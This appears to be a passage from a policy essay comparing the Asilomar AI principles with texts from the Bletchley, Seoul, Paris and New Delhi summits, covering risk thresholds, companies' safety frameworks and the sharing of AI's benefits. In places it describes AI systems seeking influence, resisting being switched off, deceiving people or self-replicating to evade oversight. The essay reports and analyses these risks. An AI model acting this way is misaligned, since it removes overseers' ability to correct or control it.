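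Burnham's "always" is stronger than Bletchley's "appropriate" oversight, and he warns about self-improvement, which the Seoul ministers left out. The G20 includes China, which agreed to none of the Seoul texts, and the United States, whose president has rejected calls for regulation. Negotiators could bring both countries in by returning to words such as "appropriate". Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now even Britain has no plan to put human control into law first.

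## Catastrophic risk and the promise of shared thresholds

Under principle 21 of the Asilomar list, planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks", such as AI escaping human control, "must" be proportionate to their expected impact. Existential risks could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Catastrophic risks also include enormous harms from which people could recover. Governments at Bletchley wrote about catastrophic harm but not existential risk, and ministers in Seoul wrote about "severe risks". Unlike the Asilomar participants, the ministers also planned to agree on thresholds for judging when a model is too dangerous without further safeguards.

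### Effort in proportion to expected impact

The expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a government compares three risks from AI over the next ten years, using invented figures:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
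| Human extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 |

A government that strictly followed principle 21 would put as much effort into preventing the catastrophe as the accident, and 800 times as much into preventing extinction. But nobody can measure the probability of extinction. A government that estimated it at 1 in a billion would calculate 8 expected deaths and spend far more on preventing industrial accidents than extinction. Both governments would be following the principle. The principle also doesn't account for whether the effort would work, which matters to anyone with a limited budget.

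In this example, nearly all the effort goes to the existential risk. The Bletchley declaration leaves out the word "existential", but its phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" includes extinction. Its more important omission is Principle 21's instruction to scale effort to the danger. Governments resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, but that wording mainly discourages them from regulating too much, whereas Principle 21 could oblige them to make an enormous effort against an unlikely danger.

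### How the Bletchley draft changed

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Bloomberg obtained a draft of the declaration that had gone to the participating governments. The draft was dated 16 October, and officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted parts of the draft. The table compares these passages with the final text, which the UK government published on 1 November.

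| Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final text, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
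| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |

"Serious" is perhaps a little stronger than "significant", but the other changes make the text milder. The word "dangerous" disappeared from all these passages, which seems deliberate. The substance changed little, because a "potentially harmful" capability is more or less a dangerous one. Developers of the most powerful systems kept their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and governments still encouraged them to be open about how they would monitor such capabilities.

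The change to the passage on control was more substantial. Many AI safety researchers expect that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to gain influence and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. The draft described that danger plainly. The final text refers to "issues of control", which could mean this danger or a chatbot that ignores its instructions. A government that thought power-seeking AI was a fantasy could agree to the final text, but not easily to the draft.

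Nobody has published the negotiators' comments, so it is unclear which governments asked for the changes. It is also unclear whether the negotiators removed the word "existential", since it does not appear in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted and Britain may never have proposed it. The word "catastrophic" was in the draft and stayed in, and both China and the United States agreed to it.

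### Upper limits and the history of life

Principle 19 cautions against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities because experts have reached no consensus on them. The Bletchley Declaration contains some of the same caution. Governments described frontier capabilities as "not fully understood" and "therefore hard to predict", and they wanted to keep their knowledge of the risks up to date "as capabilities continue to increase". Their definition of frontier AI also sets no upper limit, since it is tied to the most advanced models of the day.

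But a minister could accept all of this and still be certain that AI would never equal people at most kinds of work, since next year's models may be hard to predict even if AI's abilities have a limit. Principle 19 warns against that certainty. Governments kept the uncertainty about the near future but left out the question of how far AI could eventually go, so the verdict on principle 19 is "changed".

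Principle 20 makes a larger claim, that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on ...". Tegmark's *Life 3.0* explains this change by dividing life into three kinds. Simple organisms such as bacteria cannot redesign their bodies or their behaviour during their lifetimes. People can redesign their behaviour, by learning a language or a trade, but can make only small changes to their bodies. A third kind could redesign both, and AI might be the start of it.

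None of this is in the summit texts. The Bletchley Declaration does describe a "unique moment to act", but it means that people were adopting AI widely. The phrase follows a sentence about AI in housing, transport, education and health, where governments expected its use to grow. Governments came a little closer at the Paris summit in February 2025, where they called the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift".

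The four summit texts also fall short on the second half of principle 20, which calls for managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". Governments promised care in general terms, but none of the texts includes a budget or a way to calculate one.

### What the Seoul ministers planned

In the Ministerial Statement from the AI Seoul Summit, ministers illustrated "severe" with examples and did not define it by a number of deaths or a probability. The example in paragraph 1.3 is a model that could "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The example in paragraph 1.4 is a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by replicating autonomously.

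Paragraphs 1.2, 1.3 and W3 together amount to a procedure:

1. Define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, and measure them in context and without safeguards.
2. Consider other things that affect the risk, such as the model's limitations and tendencies, how well its safeguards resist attack, how people might use or misuse it, and how many people it reaches.
3. Identify the thresholds at which the risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations".
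4. Develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France.

The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means that such a threshold would apply to what a model could do without its safeguards. Suppose a model has enough knowledge to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but its developer has trained it to refuse. The model would still cross the threshold. Crossing it would not make the model unacceptable, but safety would depend heavily on the refusals, so somebody should check that users cannot get round them.

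A threshold is cruder than the sliding scale in principle 21, since a model just below it escapes the extra attention that a nearly identical model just above it receives. But an inspector can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas nobody can check whether a government's effort is "commensurate" with an unknown probability. This made the Seoul plan more practical, provided that someone set the thresholds.

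Ministers did not promise to set shared thresholds. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They did not decide who would adopt the proposals or what a government should do about a model that crossed a threshold. The UK government went further in its press release, where it said that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British minister who co-chaired the meeting, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

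### Four kinds of threshold

The Seoul wording also leaves open what a threshold should measure. Researchers working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguish several kinds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define them as follows:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A capability threshold combines something a model can do with the safeguards it would then need.
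- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The Beijing statement of March 2024 contains examples.
- A training compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has one: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Risk thresholds are the closest to principle 21, because they use the same two quantities as expected impact, likelihood and severity. Other industries already have them. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website. A plane that flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years at that limit would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of such a failure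 in its lifetime.

Aviation regulators can estimate risk from records of a vast number of flights, but AI developers have few past disasters to count, and their models change every few months and can do many different things. Training compute is easy to measure, but a company can make a model more dangerous without using more compute. Most developers have therefore chosen thresholds based on capabilities, which they can test, although they cannot tell from a test result how likely a disaster is.

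Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024, while the Seoul plan was supposed to be under way. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They worried that a company might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below its own threshold. Most thought that a company should announce publicly that it had crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look broader than it was.

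### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies had already agreed to set their own thresholds when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, a day before the ministers met. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI from China, whose government did not sign the Ministerial Statement. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

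In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

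The companies set the thresholds themselves. They should seek "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the thresholds. A company whose model reaches a threshold promises to continue only if it judges that its safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

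This last promise goes further than anything governments accepted in the summit texts, and further than principle 21, which does not mention stopping. But a company could avoid having to keep it, because the same company sets the threshold, tests the model, judges the safeguards and decides whether to halt. Companies must be open about all this except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

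Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt, but said the voluntary commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Yi Zeng, who directs a research centre on long-term AI in China, told the UK government that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that they would protect everyone and not just the company that set them. Governments could have made the thresholds interoperable by carrying out the ministers' plan.

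### What happened at the Paris summit

Several groups tried to have thresholds ready for the Paris summit. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* that governments agree there on the need for international thresholds and then take the first steps towards setting them. The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute scheduled a panel of experts for 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit. The panel's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the ministers' ambition from Seoul.

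The panel included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as researchers and EU officials. Some participants argued that AI was too new and too general for precise limits on risk. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when engineers began to discuss thresholds for it. They acknowledged that any threshold is partly a judgement about values, since somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough, and that a precise number can hide that judgement. The organisers' account ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

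The summit took place on 10 and 11 February. France had named it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, and governments issued a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Most of the statement is about jobs, energy, development and access to AI. On safety, governments praised the earlier summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention thresholds or severe risks.

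Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the summit should have built on the promises from Seoul but "ignored them entirely". This is slightly unfair about the companies' commitments, which the statement mentions, but accurate about the ministers' plan. No public record shows that the 27 countries issued a joint proposal before or after Paris.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If both governments meant what they said, Britain wanted the statement to cover danger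 more fully, while the United States wanted less talk of danger altogether.

Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. John Tasioulas, a philosopher writing in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, thought that Britain wanted to align itself with the United States and preferred a less cautious approach to regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

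People who wanted more on safety were also unhappy. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because the statement was too vague, and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records.

Scientific uncertainty was an obstacle. Schuett and colleagues wrote in August 2025, six months after Paris, that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. But this does not fully explain why governments proposed nothing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had by then published detailed frameworks, which METR's *Common elements* compares. Governments could have offered something equally provisional. The host's priorities probably mattered more. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", and that the organisers relegated the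 International AI Safety Report to a side event.

### How the companies' frameworks compare

Of the 20 companies that signed the commitments, 12 published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that did not, including all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung Electronics.

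The most detailed independent review of the 12 frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) scores each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The second column of scores covers the part of each framework that should set thresholds.

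| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On thresholds it would score only 39%, so even the best existing practice there is poor.

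The review covers what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. It also scores whether a process exists, not how good it is. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Other reviewers rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The review also uses Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

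These reservations don't affect the finding that matters most for principle 21, which is that no company states how much risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Nobody can tell from its framework whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people, or even a 1 in a million chance. Without a probability, nobody can work out the expected impact or check whether a company's efforts are commensurate with it.

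The thresholds are not shared either. For misuse, xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Its threshold for economic damage is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe harm". OpenAI's framework has one of the few numerical thresholds for AI that improves AI, which is met when progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

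### When a model crosses the line

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies had no clear and binding commitment to halt development if their safeguards were inadequate, although all of them had agreed, in Seoul or later, to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which require a halt in the extreme case. No company scored above 50% on this point. The four that reached 50% were:

- OpenAI, which commits to halting development at its critical thresholds but does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
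- Anthropic, which in its 2025 policy committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had released.
- Meta, which promises to stop if its safeguards fail, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI, which "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Under Meta's condition, a model could be extremely dangerous without triggering a halt if another company's model was already just as dangerous. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy contain similar clauses. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

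That reasoning can be correct for a single company, since a safeguard does little if a terrorist can use a competitor's model instead. But if every company reasoned this way, all of them could relax their safeguards once one released an unsafe model, and standards would fall to the level of the least careful developer. Principle 5 was meant to prevent this corner-cutting, but these clauses make it part of the safety policy. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors' actions.

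Companies can also change their thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, a model whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in a draft of the company's framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

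Some lawmakers have since given the frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. These laws should make frameworks harder to ignore, but California's also gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

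### The second Paris declaration

Governments returned to the subject in 2026. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, The Next Web, 2026). On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a new declaration in Paris (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

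The signatories promised to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". They named loss of control as a risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models. They committed to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, whereas in the Seoul commitments each company judged its own safeguards.

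The developers also promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This covers systems that a company never releases, which the Seoul ministers had left out of their own role in managing risks. But the declaration sets no thresholds and no date for agreeing on any, so it doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must shut it down.

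The nine countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had agreed to the Seoul plan for thresholds. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, which was one of the eight that had not published a framework. The United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not sign.

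## Shared benefit and shared prosperity

In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi on spreading the benefits of AI. Only nine countries signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety that November. Two Asilomar principles cover shared benefit. Governments kept principle 14, which says AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", but changed principle 15, which says the economic prosperity that AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".

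### When everyone benefits but one person takes most of the gain

In a hypothetical community of 100 people who each earn $20,000 a year, one person owns an AI company. AI then adds $1 million a year to the community's income. The owner gets $901,000 of it, and the other 99 people get $1,000 each.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's income | $20,000 | $921,000 |
| Income of each other person | $20,000 | $21,000 |
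| Owner's share of all income | 1% | 31% |

Everyone is better off, so AI has benefited as many people as possible, as principle 14 requires. But one person has taken 90% of the new income, so principle 15 is not met. The reverse can also happen. If AI did all the work and the government taxed the owner to give all 100 people $30,000 each, they would share the prosperity equally. But 99 of them would depend on government payments and on machines they did not control, which hardly empowers them.

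Principle 14 is easy for a company to accept, because a company can satisfy it by selling a useful product to a billion people while keeping the profit. The *Tenets* of the Partnership on AI, an industry group, promise to "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Principle 14 uses the same words, and FLI's team may have borrowed them from there.

Principle 15 is more demanding. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, a signatory, agreed with its aim but would have softened it to say that prosperity should be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population", as Conn (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*. Banavar's version would allow the result in the example if all 99 people had had the opportunity to start an AI company. Governments later moved in the same direction as Banavar.

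### Why the signatories cared

Many signatories worried about jobs. Dan Weld told Conn that AI could increase income disparity more than other recent technologies because so many people might lose their jobs. Anca Dragan asked who would control the automation if machines produced everything. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, thought that inequality was already "fracturing our societies" and that AI would make it worse, but he did not think the problem was specific to AI. If he is right, the remedy may be ordinary tax and welfare policy, which gives governments a reason to address inequality outside AI summits.

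In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), Bengio said that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously for personal gain. He thought this was much more likely in a society with a lot of violence and inequality, so a more egalitarian world would be safer. He also believed that dignity and justice required the redistribution of wealth.

Bengio offered no evidence in the interview that inequality makes misuse of AI more likely. The claim is plausible for fraud and other common crimes, because many people decide whether to commit them and poverty influences some of those decisions. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, which a single group might be able to cause, and that group could be rich or work for a government.

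His argument also supports principle 15 better than principle 14. Sharing money may leave fewer people with a motive to misuse AI, but giving more people access to powerful AI also gives more of them the means to misuse it. *Voice and Access in AI*, an Oxford white paper on countries that have little part in AI development, treats this as a dilemma because the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The ministers in Seoul faced the same dilemma. They promised easier access to AI resources for universities "and even individuals" while worrying about AI-assisted biological weapons.

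Other signatories examined the wording of principle 14 in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018). Joshua Greene explained that the point was to agree, before anyone knew who would develop the most powerful AI, that it would not belong only to whoever got it first. Patrick Lin objected to counting beneficiaries, because a policy that made a million people slightly better off by ruining a hundred could satisfy the principle, although principle 11, on human rights, would limit this. John Havens wanted people to benefit regardless of what they could afford, and suggested adding words such as "issues of wealth, GDP, notwithstanding" so that the principle would work for developing countries. Governments took up Havens's concern more fully than the others.

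### Inclusion at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration came out of a summit on AI safety, but it also has several passages on sharing AI's benefits. It says AI's opportunities should be used "for good and for all, in an inclusive manner in our countries ...". The signatories hoped AI would help achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other subjects. They also noted the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology, and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

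At the Seoul summit six months later, inclusivity became one of three main goals. The Seoul Declaration called for cooperation to bridge digital divides "between and within countries". The Statement of Intent, though mostly about testing, gave the equitable sharing of AI's benefits among countries as an ultimate purpose of the research. The Ministerial Statement devoted a section to inclusivity, which recognised that "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably". In it, ministers committed to promoting AI education and digital literacy, saw a need for joint research and training with developing countries, and wanted those countries to take part in discussions.

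"Equitably" is stronger than anything in principle 14. Few people would call it equitable for one person to get $901,000 while 99 others get $1,000 each, so the sentence on its own could cover principle 15 as well. But the measures that follow it are about education, research and participation, and all of them could succeed without changing how the community in the example divides its new income.

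### From shared wealth to national access

No summit text names a tax, a fund or any other way of redistributing AI's profits. The closest phrase is in the Ministerial Statement, where ministers recognised AI's potential for "strengthening social safety nets". A government could do that by using AI to find people who have not claimed a benefit, but it would still need to find the money to pay them.

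Principle 15 is about people sharing wealth, while the summit texts are mostly about countries gaining access to AI, along with the skills and computing power to use it. A country can gain all of these without its people sharing the proceeds. If a national conglomerate builds a data centre and keeps the profit, the country may start to catch up with richer ones while inequality within it grows.

Starting with access makes sense because countries set their own taxes, and few would let a summit set them. A poor country also can't easily tax profits that a foreign company earns elsewhere, but with electricity, data centres and trained people it could develop its own industry. A United Nations report on financing warns that countries without these things risk becoming "merely consumers" of AI from abroad, or suppliers of resources for it. Access may therefore be necessary for shared prosperity,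 though it doesn't guarantee it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, later combined the Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity principles into one on "shared benefit and prosperity". It did so in a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and added that AI should decrease inequality.

One reading of the summit clauses is that poorer states won real attention for their concerns. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish take this view of the New Delhi summit in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. They think earlier international meetings on AI marginalised many of those countries' priorities, and that New Delhi put them at the centre. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly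 to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of 194 speakers raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, and equitable access was a prominent theme.

A more sceptical reading is that inclusion costs rich states little. They can recognise that everyone should benefit without spending anything, and may profit from providing access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* contrasts UN advisers, who support sharing for development and self-determination, with Trump administration officials, who want to promote American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Governments also offered only small sums. Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* reports that the State Department added $10 million, with a further $23 million to follow, to an initiative in which Microsoft alone promised to invest more than $12 billion in poorer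 countries. Microsoft's money was a business investment, but it was over 300 times the State Department's total.

Both readings can be right about different things. Developing countries got a place on the agenda. But Narayanan and Danish also call financing for AI infrastructure a high priority and want "concrete commitments", and the Bletchley and Seoul texts contain none.

### What governments agreed in New Delhi

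According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the 2025 Paris summit kept access on the agenda and added market concentration as a concern. India hosted the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and more than half a million people attended.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". This language is close to Asilomar's. The section on resources is closer to Seoul, since governments recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable so that all countries can build and use AI "for the benefit of their citizens".

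The practical part consists of initiatives that countries may join:

- a charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI
- a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy
- a shared store of tools and tests for trustworthy AI
- a network of scientific institutions
- principles for retraining workers

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Governments "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising support. They took note of the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", although the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes it as "a collective commitment" adopted in the declaration. India launched MAITRI, a platform that is meant to connect governments and researchers with the building blocks of AI so that each country doesn't have to start from nothing. No government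 promised a particular amount of money or computing power in the declaration.

These modest terms help to explain the long list of supporters. The embassy's version has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. It includes Russia, Iran and every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye. The United States and Britain signed after refusing to do so in Paris a year earlier, and China signed after agreeing to none of the Seoul texts. But only 12 of Africa's 54 countries signed, which is surprising for a declaration about including poorer states. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported two more names on 24 February, and the South Centre counted 92 signatories by March.

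*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures they had neglected. Better performance in Swahili or Bengali would serve principle 14 directly. But a critic writing for Tech Policy Press argued that the real goal was to deploy AI on an enormous scale, with little regard for harm to people or the environment. Mark Brakel of FLI complained instead that risks such as loss of control were "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but were missing from the official outcome.

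### The money and computing power that followed

Companies promised far more money than governments did. The first four rows of the table come from Nolan's report, and the last row lists a proposal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecom arm, Jio | $110 billion over seven years | AI and data infrastructure |
| Adani Group | $100 billion by 2035 | Data centres running on renewable power |
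| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 | Investment across the Global South |
| Google | $60 million | Funds for AI in government and science |
| UN Global Fund on AI (proposed) | $3 billion | Skills, data and computing power in developing countries |

India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in the country within two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) put the infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion between them, but their plans run for seven years or more, so much of that money would arrive after the minister's two years. The money is also only pledged, and the companies expect a return on it. Cheap computing power could help thousands of Indian start-ups, while the profits from the data centres would go to the two companies' shareholders.

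Of the proposals made at the summit, Guterres's fund is the closest to redistribution. He told delegates that $3 billion was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN Geneva, 2026). Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* explains that governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding voluntarily. With no levy on company revenue, the fund would not automatically grow with AI companies' profits. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from the lowest of five levels of AI capacity to the second within two to four years.

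A $3 billion fund would pay for little infrastructure. The South Centre quotes industry estimates of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt for building a data centre in the cheaper parts of the Asia-Pacific region. At $6 million, the whole fund would pay for 500 megawatts for all developing countries, with nothing left for chips, electricity or training. In Africa, construction can cost 10–20% more than the global average.

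Governments had not set up the Global AI Fund by July 2026. Guterres was still planning to present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. A UN-supported network for sharing expertise, a cheaper project, had made more progress. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for it.

Wealthier countries may be able to meet some of Africa's need for computing power at little cost. At a session in New Delhi, the Kenyan computer scientist Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needed 2.5 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. About 285 chips running day and night would supply that. India's public computing scheme has around 38,000, enough to supply a year's worth in under three days.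 Gitau's estimate must leave out the training of frontier models, which takes far more computing power.

Martin Tisné warned the same session about underused "white elephant" data centres, and he wanted more spending on open-source software and on ways to share data while protecting privacy. Vilas Dhar compared AI "diffusion", a word in the title of the New Delhi charter, to trickle-down economics, the theory that wealth at the top eventually reaches everyone else.

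### Who has gained so far

Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, though they have only about a fifth of its population. That infrastructure is needed to build and run AI, but people in other countries can still benefit from it. A farmer in Kenya, for example, can get useful advice from a model in Virginia. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market by the time of the summit, so Indians were gaining a great deal from using a product whose profits went to an American company. As in the community of 100, the benefits of AI can spread widely across countries while the income it produces stays concentrated.

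Dependence on foreign suppliers also leaves users exposed. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said in New Delhi that governments and hospitals needed their own access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered them American technology on which to build their own systems and rejected centralised global oversight. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. In November 2026, it and nine other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

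India can offer a huge market and skilled engineers in return, which most poor countries cannot. Delegates at a Chinese-hosted conference in Shanghai that July warned that rival blocs could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

It is harder to tell how the gains are spreading within countries, because the figures from New Delhi are totals for whole countries and companies. The South Centre points out that gig workers and people who label data for AI systems have no influence over how AI is changing their working conditions, and that small businesses mostly have to accept what larger firms offer. This is evidence about power more than income. The usage data that companies promised to publish could show which workers use AI and for what. To judge whether people are sharing the prosperity,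 as principle 15 requires, researchers would also need to know how the gains are divided among wages, lower prices and profit.

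## Principles that would bind governments: weapons, surveillance and concentrated power

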